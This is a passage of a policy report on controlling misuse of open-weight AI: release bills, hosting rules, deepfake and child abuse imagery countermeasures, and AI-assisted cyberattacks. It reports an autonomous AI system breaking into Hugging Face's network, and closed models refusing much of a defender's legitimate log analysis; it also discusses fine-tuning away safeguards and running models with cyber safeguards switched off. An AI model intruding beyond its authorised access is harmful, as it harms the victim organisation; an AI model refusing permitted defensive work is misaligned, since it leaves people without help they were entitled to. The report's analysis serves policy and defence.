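Whether other bills would limit open release depends on their wording. The Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* defines deployment to include releasing an open-source system. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the bill would prohibit deployment unless the developer took part in federal testing, and would require developers to hand over weights and training data on request. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the office of Representative Ted Lieu, in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE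 KILL SWITCH* (2026). No developer can do that to a model running on someone else's computer, so a literal reading would forbid publishing the weights of any model the bill covers.

The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), which its sponsor has since revised, counts unauthorised access to a model's weights, or unauthorised changes to them, as a critical safety incident. This makes sense for a closed model, but an open model's licence usually authorises both. The text also excludes from "catastrophic risk" any information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than an AI model. In effect, the bill would measure marginal risk against books and websites rather than against rival models. A developer therefore couldn't excuse a dangerous release by pointing to a competitor's, which avoids the problem of successive releases that each add a little risk but together add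 a lot.

### Hosts and cloud companies

After a model's weights are published, any control depends on the companies that store and run models. MacCarthy argues that a US ban on a particular dangerous model could apply to Hugging Face, where people download weights, and to the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where they run them. Ordinary companies would then avoid the model, and others would have to look for it on the illicit markets where stolen credit cards are sold.

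Hardware is a serious obstacle to running the largest models. Kimi K3 has nearly three trillion weights, which take up about 1.5 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each, a common form of compression. Just holding them in memory takes about nineteen high-end chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few individuals own that much hardware, so most would have to rent it or use a hosted version.

A company that hosts the model can filter requests, but one that only rents out chips may know little about what its customers run on them. A rule for cloud companies would therefore be more effective if it also covered large chip rentals. Even then, someone could take a model whose safeguards have been removed, run it in a country that doesn't enforce such rules, and sell access abroad.

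Most of this doesn't apply to smaller models, because they run on a single chip or a laptop. Downloading is easier to police than use, but Casper and colleagues note that Hugging Face can struggle to find and remove models that break its policies. A ban on one famous model would be easier to apply than a general rule against dangerous models, though people could still rename the banned model and upload it again. The problem is somewhat different on platforms that host image generators, where many of the harmful models are small add-ons made by users.

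### The developer outside the rules

The usual objection to these rules is that released weights can't be recalled and that a single developer outside the rules can defeat them. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who argues that an American ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and child abuse images without expecting perfect enforcement. Like the comparison with online piracy, this analogy fits casual misuse much better than an attack that needs only one malicious actor to get a copy.

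A stronger reply is that very few companies can train a leading model. A rule therefore needs to bind only the ten or so developers whose models millions of users depend on. Most of those developers answer to one of two governments.

The lags that Raschka measured on 3 December give a rough idea of what each government could achieve alone. Suppose one of them had kept its own companies from publishing models as strong as China's Kimi K3.1 Pro or Amazon's Ergo:

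| Who restricts release | Best remaining open model | Lag behind closed models | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | None |
| United States only | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | None |
| China only | Ergo | 177 days | 84 days |

If both had done so, the best open model would have come from a company elsewhere, such as France's Mistral, and the delay would probably have been longer. These figures measure general ability at one point in time, and the gap for a particular dangerous skill could be quite different. China's restrictions might also cause a delay of more than 84 days over time, since American developers would have fewer Chinese models to build on. But an American rule alone would hardly delay a determined attacker, which supports the objection, though it could still reduce casual misuse of American models.

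The small number of capable developers is also temporary. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024), Withers expected that rising costs and secrecy might make open models fall further behind closed ones. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the gap was 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, while Hugging Face's estimate for autumn 2026 is two to five months. The methods differ, but the gap doesn't seem to have widened. A given level of ability also gets cheaper to reach. At the combined rates of hardware and algorithmic improvement used earlier, a model that only ten companies can afford today would cost between an eighth and a quarter as much in a year.

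Distillation could bring in new developers even faster. The White House blames it for Kimi K3's rise, but Uren cites an OpenAI strategist and an independent researcher who both think it contributed less than the White House claims. If they are right, restricting release gains more time, because a new developer still has to do most of the work itself.

Like tamper resistance, release rules therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but they also stop people who could have undone a safeguard. They gain much time only if China and the United States both adopt them. MacCarthy thinks this is feasible for narrow shared dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that the United States would have more leverage if it required safety testing for every model sold in its market, open or closed. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting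 incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but neither step limits what a developer may publish.

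## What has worked against sexual deepfakes and child abuse imagery?

For most threats, nobody can count the attempts at misuse that a safeguard or release rule has stopped. Measures against sexual imagery are easier to compare, because the misuse is widespread and much of it happens on public websites. Kamachee and colleagues trace most of this misuse to a small number of open-weight image and video generators. One developer tried a technical measure and removed sexual pictures from its training data. The main site for sharing such models tried a governance measure and banned those that depict real people.

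A sexual deepfake is a fake sexual picture or video of a real person who didn't agree to it. AI-generated child abuse imagery may show a real child or an invented one, and British law forbids both. Nobody has a legitimate use for a model that makes child abuse images. But many adults want legal pornography, and a model that can make it can usually make deepfakes too, so removing the ability to make sexual images also takes away a legal use.

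### How much there is

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to find and remove child abuse imagery, identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). That is 2.8 times the previous year's rate. The number of AI videos it found grew even faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025 (IWF, 2026, *Harm without limits*). AI material is still a small part of what the charity deals with, but it is now so realistic that analysts can often identify a fake only because they recognise the child and know that the scene never happened.

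US technology companies must report any child abuse imagery they discover on their services to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. However, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, Amazon sent over 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after scanning data meant for training AI, and these contained nothing useful about offenders or victims. An updated version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page puts the 2025 total at more than 400,000. About 182,000 reports concern people who possessed such imagery, made it or tried to make it.

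Neither the IWF nor NCMEC can measure how much child abuse imagery people produce. The IWF counts what its analysts find, and they can't see private chats or offline computers. NCMEC depends on companies that can see what their users do, so its numbers mostly describe hosted services and leave out people who run open-weight models at home.

For deepfakes of adults, the best figures count models instead of images. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on CivitAI at the end of 2024, with almost 15 million downloads in total. Most were small add-ons that teach an image generator one person's appearance. Of the roughly 2,100 deepfake models examined more closely, 96% depicted women, and some of the people depicted had only a few thousand followers online. People can also use these add-ons to make harmless pictures, so the downloads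 show how available the tools are but not how many deepfakes people made.

### What filtering did to Stable Diffusion

Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.0, an image generator, in August 2022. Its training data included a lot of pornography, and users could easily switch off the filter that came with the model. For version 2.0, released three months later, the company used an automated filter to remove adult content from the training data. Kamachee and colleagues compared what people on CivitAI had done with each generation of the model.

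| On CivitAI | Stable Diffusion 1.x | Stable Diffusion 2.x | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images found with three sexual search terms | Over 179,000 | 128 | About 1,400-fold |
| Sexual model variants | 37,075 | 186 | About 200-fold |
| Other model variants (calculated) | About 76,000 | About 930 | About 80-fold |
| Sexual variants for each other variant | 0.49 | 0.20 | About 2.5-fold |

Kamachee and colleagues present this as a success for data filtering, and the first two rows appear to support that, but people also made far fewer variants of 2.x for every other purpose. Judging by the ratios in the last row, 2.x was about 80 times less popular for non-sexual uses. After allowing for that, the remaining difference is that about one in three variants of 1.x was sexual, compared with about one in six for 2.x. Adjusting the image counts in the same way would require a matching count of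 ordinary images.

The 2.5-fold figure may be too low, because the filter itself could have made 2.x unpopular. One Reddit user wrote that people abandoned the model "because it can not generate any NSFW content". If the people who wanted explicit content were also the ones building tools and add-ons, others may have followed them back to 1.x. But users also complained that 2.0 was bad at depicting celebrities and imitating artists, so the loss of sexual content wasn't the only change.

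The filter probably prevented little harm under either explanation. If 2.x was unpopular for other reasons, few would-be abusers started with it. If the filter drove them away, they went back to 1.x, which anyone could still download. In the earlier formula, efficacy may have been high, but either coverage was tiny or displacement was close to 1.

Users also got a better alternative in August 2024, when another company released a stronger open-weight image generator. Hawkins and colleagues found a jump in new celebrity models on CivitAI that month. By December, 44% of the add-ons they examined for the new generator depicted real people.

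Filtering might have achieved much more if Stability AI had done it for version 1.0, when users had no comparable open model to go back to. DALL-E 2, which OpenAI released four months before Stable Diffusion, is weak evidence for this. OpenAI filtered its training data and kept the weights private, and Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used the model to make deepfakes of individuals on a large scale. But OpenAI also blocked prompts, checked the images and suspended accounts, so we can't tell from this case what filtering alone would have done. Even if Stability AI had filtered version 1.0, another developer might have released an unfiltered model soon afterwards.

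### Why Wan 2.x turned out differently

Alibaba also reported filtering sexual content out of the training data for Wan, its open-weight video generator. Yet the Wan 2.x models became the most popular for sexual AI video in the communities that Kamachee and colleagues studied. Among ten open video generators, Wan 2.x accounted for 40% of the search results on sexual Reddit forums and 16% on ordinary ones. On CivitAI and a site that archives its content, it accounted for 62% of sexual model results and 41% of the others. Wan's shares of sexual and other finished videos on CivitAI were nearly equal, at 94% and 91%.

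The video figures suggest that people often chose Wan because it was the best open video generator available. Its filter may also have missed a lot. Alibaba's technical report describes the filtering in one sentence, and the company didn't answer the researchers' questions. The researchers reasonably conclude that the filtering was not a strong safeguard, but nobody outside Alibaba can tell whether it failed because it missed too much or because users restored the missing ability.

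Restoring a model's ability to generate sexual imagery is much easier than restoring its knowledge of biology, where good training material is scarce. Pornography is widely available online, and anyone can judge the result by looking at it. Thousands of add-ons on CivitAI already restore this ability in video generators, so most users don't need to train anything.

Filtering only child abuse images out of the training data is not enough. The IWF points out that a model that has learned about children and about sexual activity can combine the two. A developer would also have to remove adult sexual content, as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 2.0, or add another safeguard.

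Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Kamachee and colleagues cite an unlearning method for image generators that withstood up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual content but still let the model learn from harmless pictures. But most unlearning methods for these models break easily, and researchers have tested them mainly on images. As with language models, such step counts are tentative until outsiders have tried to break the safeguard.

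Developers have made little use of existing methods. Kamachee and colleagues found four mentions of training data curation in the documents for the ten video generators, all shorter than a paragraph, and no mention of testing the model after fine-tuning. Wan's single sentence on filtering would have satisfied a law that only required developers to filter, so the law would also need to require a tampering test.

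### CivitAI's rules before and after the ban

CivitAI's early rules prohibited sexual or suggestive images of real people but didn't clearly prohibit models for making them. Hawkins and colleagues found that an uploader could stay within the rules by advertising a model with innocent pictures. The site also let users offer rewards for custom work. According to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026), some requests for a real person's likeness carried a notice that allowed only "worksafe" images. The site could not enforce that limit once someone had downloaded the finished model.

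CivitAI enforced its rule on children better. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site for making photorealistic images of minors, and CivitAI reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse imagery. A platform can evidently keep out much of what it looks for. CivitAI could also have focused on a few uploaders, since all the celebrity models came from 2,804 accounts and one account had uploaded 975 of them.

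Payment companies got CivitAI to change its policy after years of criticism had failed to. In April 2025, the site responded to their pressure by stopping people from earning money on content that showed real people and making that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Its card processor wasn't satisfied, and the site lost card payments from 23 May, 404 Media reported in *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. That month the site also banned all models of real people, citing both the payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

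Users had already begun saving the models. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), a study of eight sites that host or list image generators, found that a large number of CivitAI models appeared on an archive site on 24 April 2025, the day after the first rule change. When the full ban came, volunteers re-uploaded over 5,000 models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face's rules prohibited sexual content made without consent, but Kamachee and colleagues report that some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests.

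Those 5,000 models equal about a seventh of the celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues counted on CivitAI. The volunteers probably saved the popular ones first, and other copies went elsewhere, so the ban removed less than six-sevenths of the useful supply. Still, it probably made much of that supply harder to get. In data up to May 2026, Wang and colleagues found only 935 models advertised for imitating real people across all eight sites. But they searched by keyword, while Hawkins and colleagues used CivitAI's tag, and uploaders may have learned to avoid obvious words, so the difference between the two counts isn't a reliable measure of the fall.

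Wang and colleagues also found that 41% of the nearly 24,000 models in their collection had copies or listings on more than one site, and that 12% remained available after the original site had banned them. These figures cover everything the sites prohibit or restrict, including ordinary pornography and copyright infringement, not just deepfakes. The archive mostly lists models and links to files that other companies store, so those companies could break the links by acting together. That makes this kind of displacement easier to reduce than people switching from Stable Diffusion 2.x to copies of 1.x on their own computers.

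Some CivitAI users moved to a rival site, which announced similar restrictions in July 2025, again because of payment companies. Payment companies can put pressure on each site that users move to, while a site's own rules apply only there. This pressure works less well on sites that don't need card payments, and CivitAI itself turned to cryptocurrency. Payment companies also aren't accountable to voters, and they may cut off legal adult content along with the abuse.

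### Did fewer people share deepfakes?

Reducing the number of available models matters only if people make or share fewer deepfakes. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. It examines two events in spring 2025. On 28 April, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which made it a federal crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later, one of the best-known deepfake sites closed after a company it depended on withdrew its service.

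The researchers followed three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025. They used activity in each forum's other pornographic sections to estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without the two events. Deepfake posts or requests rose above that estimate on all three forums and remained above it for a prolonged period. The researchers saw no sign that the forums were taking deepfakes down.

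They interpret this as displacement, and some of it probably was. But only 1,880 people posted media on the site that closed, while the two forums whose contributors they could count each had over 10,000 in the relevant sections. On one of these forums, activity began to rise before either event. Better tools could also explain part of the increase, since AI video became convincing in 2025, and that wouldn't show up in the other pornographic sections.

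CivitAI's restrictions came in the same few weeks, so the study is also indirect evidence about them. The ban didn't bring deepfake sharing on these forums below the expected level within four months. It may have kept the rise smaller than it would otherwise have been, but the study can't show whether it did.

### What the laws cover

Laws can apply to the person who makes or shares an image, the site that hosts it, or the model used to make it. Most early laws dealt with images, and governments have only recently begun to regulate models too.

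| Law | Whom it reaches | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | People who publish sexual images without consent, and platforms that don't remove them | Crime since May 2025, removal duty since May 2026 |
| UK offence on abuse-image generators | People who make, adapt, possess or supply a model designed for child abuse imagery | Enacted, with up to five years in prison |
| South Korean deepfake law | People who make, share, possess or view sexual deepfakes | Enacted after a wave of cases in 2024 |
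| Arkansas Act 827 | Developers of image generators without reasonable safeguards | Enacted in April 2025 |
| Revised EU directive on child sexual abuse | People who create, fine-tune, possess or distribute models designed for abuse imagery | Still under negotiation in March 2026 |

The Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image after a valid request. Platforms had a year to prepare, so this duty took effect nearly eight months after the forum study's data end. The study shows that passing the law didn't deter people on those forums, but it doesn't measure how well enforced removal works. Experience with child abuse imagery suggests that removal can be fast when hosts cooperate. NCMEC sent companies 172,000 notices in 2025, covering both AI-generated and other images, and the average item came down in 2.6 days. Hugging Face took much longer to remove some deepfake models,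 though NCMEC's notices concern plainly illegal content.

The argument for acting on models is that removing one image doesn't stop anyone from making another. By October 2026 Britain had made it illegal to adapt or distribute AI models designed for child abuse imagery, according to bdnews24.com's news report *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). The offence covers people who train or trade add-ons that adapt models for this purpose, even if police can't link them to a particular image. It doesn't cover the developer of a general image generator that others have adapted. Campaigners want a further law requiring companies to build models that can't be used to make this imagery. No developer can promise that for an open-weight model, so a workable law would have to specify how much tampering a model must withstand.

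The Arkansas law comes closest to this. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that lacked "reasonable safeguards" if someone used its model to make a deepfake. A court would presumably have to decide whether filtering like Alibaba's is reasonable. The law could make filtering more common without prescribing a method, but Arkansas will struggle to enforce it against a developer abroad.

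American federal law had no explicit ban on abuse-image generators as of March 2026, according to the IWF. Prosecutors can use ordinary child abuse laws against someone who produces AI abuse imagery of a real child, and obscenity law when the child is invented. A district court has held that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated material.

Police have had some success against organised groups. In early 2025 they made dozens of arrests connected to an international community of hundreds of people who shared AI-generated abuse imagery. Ofcom, which enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, has moved more slowly against forums. By the time the deepfake study was published, Ofcom had sent formal requests for information to two of the study's three forums, but sharing on both continued to grow.

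### Grok and the limits of closed models

Keeping a model's weights private doesn't help if the developer allows the abuse. Elon Musk's company xAI runs Grok as a closed service and had deliberately let its video generator produce sexual content. In late December 2025, many people began using Grok's image editing feature to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. At its peak, the feature produced 7,751 sexualised images in an hour, according to an analysis cited by Kamachee and colleagues. The feature was part of a major social network, so users didn't need add-ons, special hardware or knowledge of where to look.

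Unlike an open-weight developer, xAI could still restrict Grok after releasing it. Musk's social network, X, limited some of the images after a public backlash, though Grok could still make them. Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store, according to an NBC News report listed in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). A similar threat would not have worked against a model already on people's computers.

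A closed service can also report offenders to the police, if it collects the right information and passes it on. More than half of the reports xAI sent to NCMEC in 2025 lacked enough detail to identify the country where the offence happened. NCMEC says the company's reports improved considerably in early 2026.

### Casual and determined offenders

Many people who make sexual deepfakes never handle a model's weights. They upload a photo to an app or website that generates the deepfake for them. Kamachee and colleagues cite a count of 24 million visitors to 34 such services in one month of 2023. The users are often very young. According to the IWF, more than 80% of the people police arrested after the 2024 cases in South Korea were teenagers.

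This weakens the case for data filtering as a source of friction. Filtering adds work for whoever builds the app, but they need to restore the missing ability only once, and their customers then face no extra difficulty. Filtering does stop people who download the original model and use it unmodified, but few of the teenagers do that.

Payment companies, app stores and search engines are better placed to stop casual offenders, because the apps have to be easy to find and usually charge money. Payment companies can force a large business to change its rules within weeks, as they did with CivitAI. No one has yet reliably measured how many deepfakes this prevented, and the overall trend is still bad. In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of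 fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those images may have come from ordinary editing software.

By contrast, IWF analysts report that open models remain the "tool of choice" for determined offenders because the models run offline and nobody monitors them. Some dark web forums even ban members who use services such as Grok to make abuse imagery, for fear that the company could identify them. Proper logging therefore deters these offenders only from using closed models. One forum offered 202 models for abuse imagery when analysts examined it in December 2025, and members also exchange the images needed to train more. Hosting rules and payment companies can't stop those exchanges, so criminal law and police work are the main remaining measures against models already in circulation.

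Safeguards in future models could still limit how much better these offenders' tools become. The number of abuse videos rose from 13 to 3,443 as open video generators improved, and the IWF expects offenders to benefit again as open models catch up with today's closed ones. If the developer of the next leading open generator removed sexual content thoroughly, offenders would have to restore it themselves or use an older model. They have the material to try restoring it, so the removal would probably only delay them at best. It would achieve very little if a rival released an equally good generator without the filter, as happened with images.

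## Which measures matter most against AI-assisted cyberattacks?

An AI model that is good at finding software flaws helps attackers break in, but it also helps defenders fix those flaws. Removing that skill from the model would also take it away from people who protect hospitals and banks. Security work outside the model looks more useful for now, because it can stop an intrusion whichever model the attacker used.

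### Why hacking skill is hard to remove

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects people to use frontier AI to search open-source software extensively for flaws, because anyone can read the code, according to Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*. A program's volunteer maintainer and a criminal who wants to attack its users can give a model the same code and the same request.

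Hacking also relies on abilities that developers want in every model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sees hacking ability as a by-product of general progress in autonomy, reasoning and coding, according to gentic.news. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the lead of the best closed models more to their reliability over long operations than to basic security knowledge. Filtering can remove knowledge, but making a model less reliable over long tasks would also make it worse at ordinary programming.

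OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss better at hacking is consistent with this, since the extra training barely helped. Removing specialised training may therefore have little effect too, although gpt-oss was much weaker than today's models.

The main evidence on removing hacking ability from a large model is still Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered its exploitation score from 90.5% to 81%. The released model is strong at programming, but its benchmark results can't show how much coding ability it lost to the cuts. Deeper cuts would presumably weaken its coding more, because they would have to remove material on debugging and networks that ordinary programmers also use. Anthropic's small GRAM models had a removable cybersecurity module, but Anthropic didn't test them on hacking.

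The earlier Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why. A distilled model would presumably learn little about subjects the original model refuses to discuss. If that is what happened, closed models' refusals unintentionally limited K3's hacking ability, and Moonshot overcame that limit in about three months.

### How far open models trail in hacking

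AISI estimated in July 2026 that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each open model with a closed one that performed about as well and counts the months between their releases.

The estimate uses two kinds of test. Narrow tasks each test a particular skill, such as cryptography or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, which ranged from some that a data analyst might manage to eight that require a decade of experience. Cyber ranges are simulated company networks in which a model must carry out an entire attack by itself. Each model had ten attempts at one range, The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

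| Open model | Closed model with similar results | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Narrow tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | Narrow tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | The Last Ones | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | Three newer ranges | 4 to 5 months |

AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it probably overstated their lag slightly. A separate study, described by 4o4-ai, used time estimates from ten security professionals and put GLM-5, an earlier model, 5.7 months behind.

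The last row of the table comes from an update in December. Kimi K3 had already overtaken GLM-5.2 in July, in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart. CAISI (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. A second test used 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The best closed models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, on 20 of the 41 on average, while K3 did so on none.

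K3.1 Pro closed much of that distance. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new ranges with stronger security. On one of them, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two (Martin, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, 2026). On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, but the results suggest that they are similarly capable. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and AISI didn't have to modify it first.

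AISI concludes that the gap between open and closed models has "broadly held" while openly available models have become more capable. Closed models have also improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, tested with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into AISI's hardest cyber range, a test network with no deliberately planted way in, in every completed run. K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both failed on the same range.

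In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a frontier model could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a lead of four to seven months means closed models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open-weight models can. Newer models have outpaced the trend, so the difference may be larger.

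Attackers may also get a first chance at success sooner than an average lag suggests. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, and K3 completed it in one of ten attempts in July. K3 was far less reliable than the best closed models, which succeeded six or seven times in ten, but an attacker who can tolerate failed attempts can try again.

Retrying is cheap. Martin reports that each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42 to run, which allows a rough estimate of what Moonshot's cuts added to an attacker's bill:

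expected cost per success = cost of one attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

At $42 per attempt and three successes in ten, a successful attack costs an average of $140 ($42 ÷ 0.3), assuming failed attempts cost as much as successful ones. If the cuts lowered success on whole attacks in the same proportion as on the exploitation test, the success rate without them would have been about 33.5% and the cost per success about $125. The cuts would then have added about $15, which would deter hardly anyone.

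### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

The NCSC reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used software built for authorised security testing, which lets an AI model run much of an intrusion by itself. The agency attributed the attacks' low cost partly to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers sell access to models without permission, so an attacker can use a closed model without opening an account with its developer.

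The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. The NCSC said the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack, but let them work faster, more cheaply and more thoroughly. The marginal risk from AI has so far been more attacks of a familiar kind.

American agencies describe much the same pattern. The FBI's 5 December warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), dates the campaigns to at least October ("super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI). The targets included government, law enforcement and other critical infrastructure around the world. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has responded to "numerous" such attacks. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

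This evidence barely distinguishes attacks that use open models from those that use closed ones. The NCSC mentioned both as sources of cheap AI without saying how many attackers used each. The FBI's technical description names one of the attack tools, ARTEX, but no AI model. Company data can't provide the comparison either. Anthropic found from misuse of its own models that attackers no longer need great technical skill to work through every stage of an attack, but it can't see what people do with anyone else's models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched.

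K3.1 Pro can't have started the rise, which began in September, because nobody outside Moonshot's testing could use the model until late October. Weaker open models, or resold access to closed ones, were therefore enough to start it. Removing hacking skill from the next leading open model would leave both available, and it wouldn't affect attackers who rely on resellers.

### When closed models refused a defender

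Restrictions on closed models can also hinder defence. In July 2026, Hugging Face discovered that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its internal network. The intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts.

Hugging Face wanted AI to help analyse its logs, which were full of material left by the attack. It first tried closed models through their developers' commercial services, but the safety filters blocked the requests, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to the company's later report, quoted in Fortune (2026).

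The team then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. The Stack quotes the company describing a second benefit, that the attacker's data stayed in-house. A few days later, OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the intrusion. Sherman (2026) notes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an American model attacked an American company, which defended itself with a Chinese model.

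The case is a good reason not to assume that every cyber safeguard improves security. An investigator's request can look much like an attacker's, and a company in an emergency has little time to prove who it is. If Z.ai had thoroughly removed knowledge of attacks from GLM-5.2, Hugging Face might have had no good alternative.

The Hugging Face case doesn't show that defenders need open weights in particular. Anthropic could have arranged in advance to exempt a vetted security team from its filters, which would have solved most of the problem. Hugging Face is also an unusual victim. Unlike a small hospital, it has the staff and hardware to run a large model at short notice, and its business depends on people using open models.

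Vetted access would need to extend beyond the largest technology companies and continue through sudden policy changes. The American export order in June led Anthropic to disable two models worldwide, including for any defenders who were using them. Martin reports that in December Anthropic decided to stop every customer from using Claude to find ways to break encryption, apparently including researchers who test encryption to strengthen it.

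### Basic security and faster patching

The NCSC said in its November statement that good security practice could have prevented "nearly everything" it has seen. Its examples were a forgotten key and an unprotected connection between programs, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which AI can now find in minutes. Closing such gaps works equally well against open models, closed models and human hackers.

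This strongly supports basic security, with two qualifications. The NCSC can only judge the attacks it has seen, and it may have missed quieter ones. Organisations also won't necessarily prevent every attack they could, since many still haven't followed similar advice that security agencies have given for years. The agency's figure is therefore closer to an upper limit on what better practice could achieve than a forecast.

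Much of the FBI's advice is about keeping up with the speed of automated attacks:

- Systems should cut off stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, and staff can review the decision afterwards.
- Programs should use short-lived credentials with narrow permissions, because attackers look for permanent ones.
- Organisations should test their networks continuously with automated tools, since an occasional test by people mostly measures resistance to attackers who work at human speed.
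- They should first fix the weaknesses that lead to critical systems, even if a standard list ranks others as more severe.

The NCSC says current attack tools are also noisy, so defenders can detect them fairly easily. That advantage may disappear if the next tools are designed to hide their activity better.

Patching, which means fixing software flaws and installing the fixes, has sped up a great deal. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in early November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed over a thousand in a month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials hadn't yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting flaws. These numbers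 are encouraging, but they count published fixes, which protect only those who install them and also show attackers where the flaws were. The NCSC now wants organisations to install patches within hours and connect fewer systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

Early access to stronger closed models lets defenders find flaws before most attackers can. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that Anthropic announced a cybersecurity programme called Project Glasswing together with Mythos Preview, and at first gave the model only to a small group of organisations. Witts (2026) writes in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* that the British government uses frontier models to look for vulnerabilities in its own systems.

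David Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defensive systems aren't yet mature enough to rely on. An attacker can accept an AI agent that fails seven times in ten, but a company can't risk a defensive agent shutting down its payment system by mistake.

### Takedowns and arrests

Police action has had little visible effect so far. When the FBI issued its warning in December, it announced no arrests or charges and didn't identify the groups responsible.

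Removing attack software from a hosting site has the same weakness as removing a model's weights. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, took down ARTEX on 8 October. Researchers found 8,427 installations of it exposed on the internet between June and late November, and 90% of them first appeared after the takedown, according to figures in ThreatRoundup. Some installations belong to legitimate security testers, and the removal may have prevented others, but it clearly didn't stop the tool from spreading.

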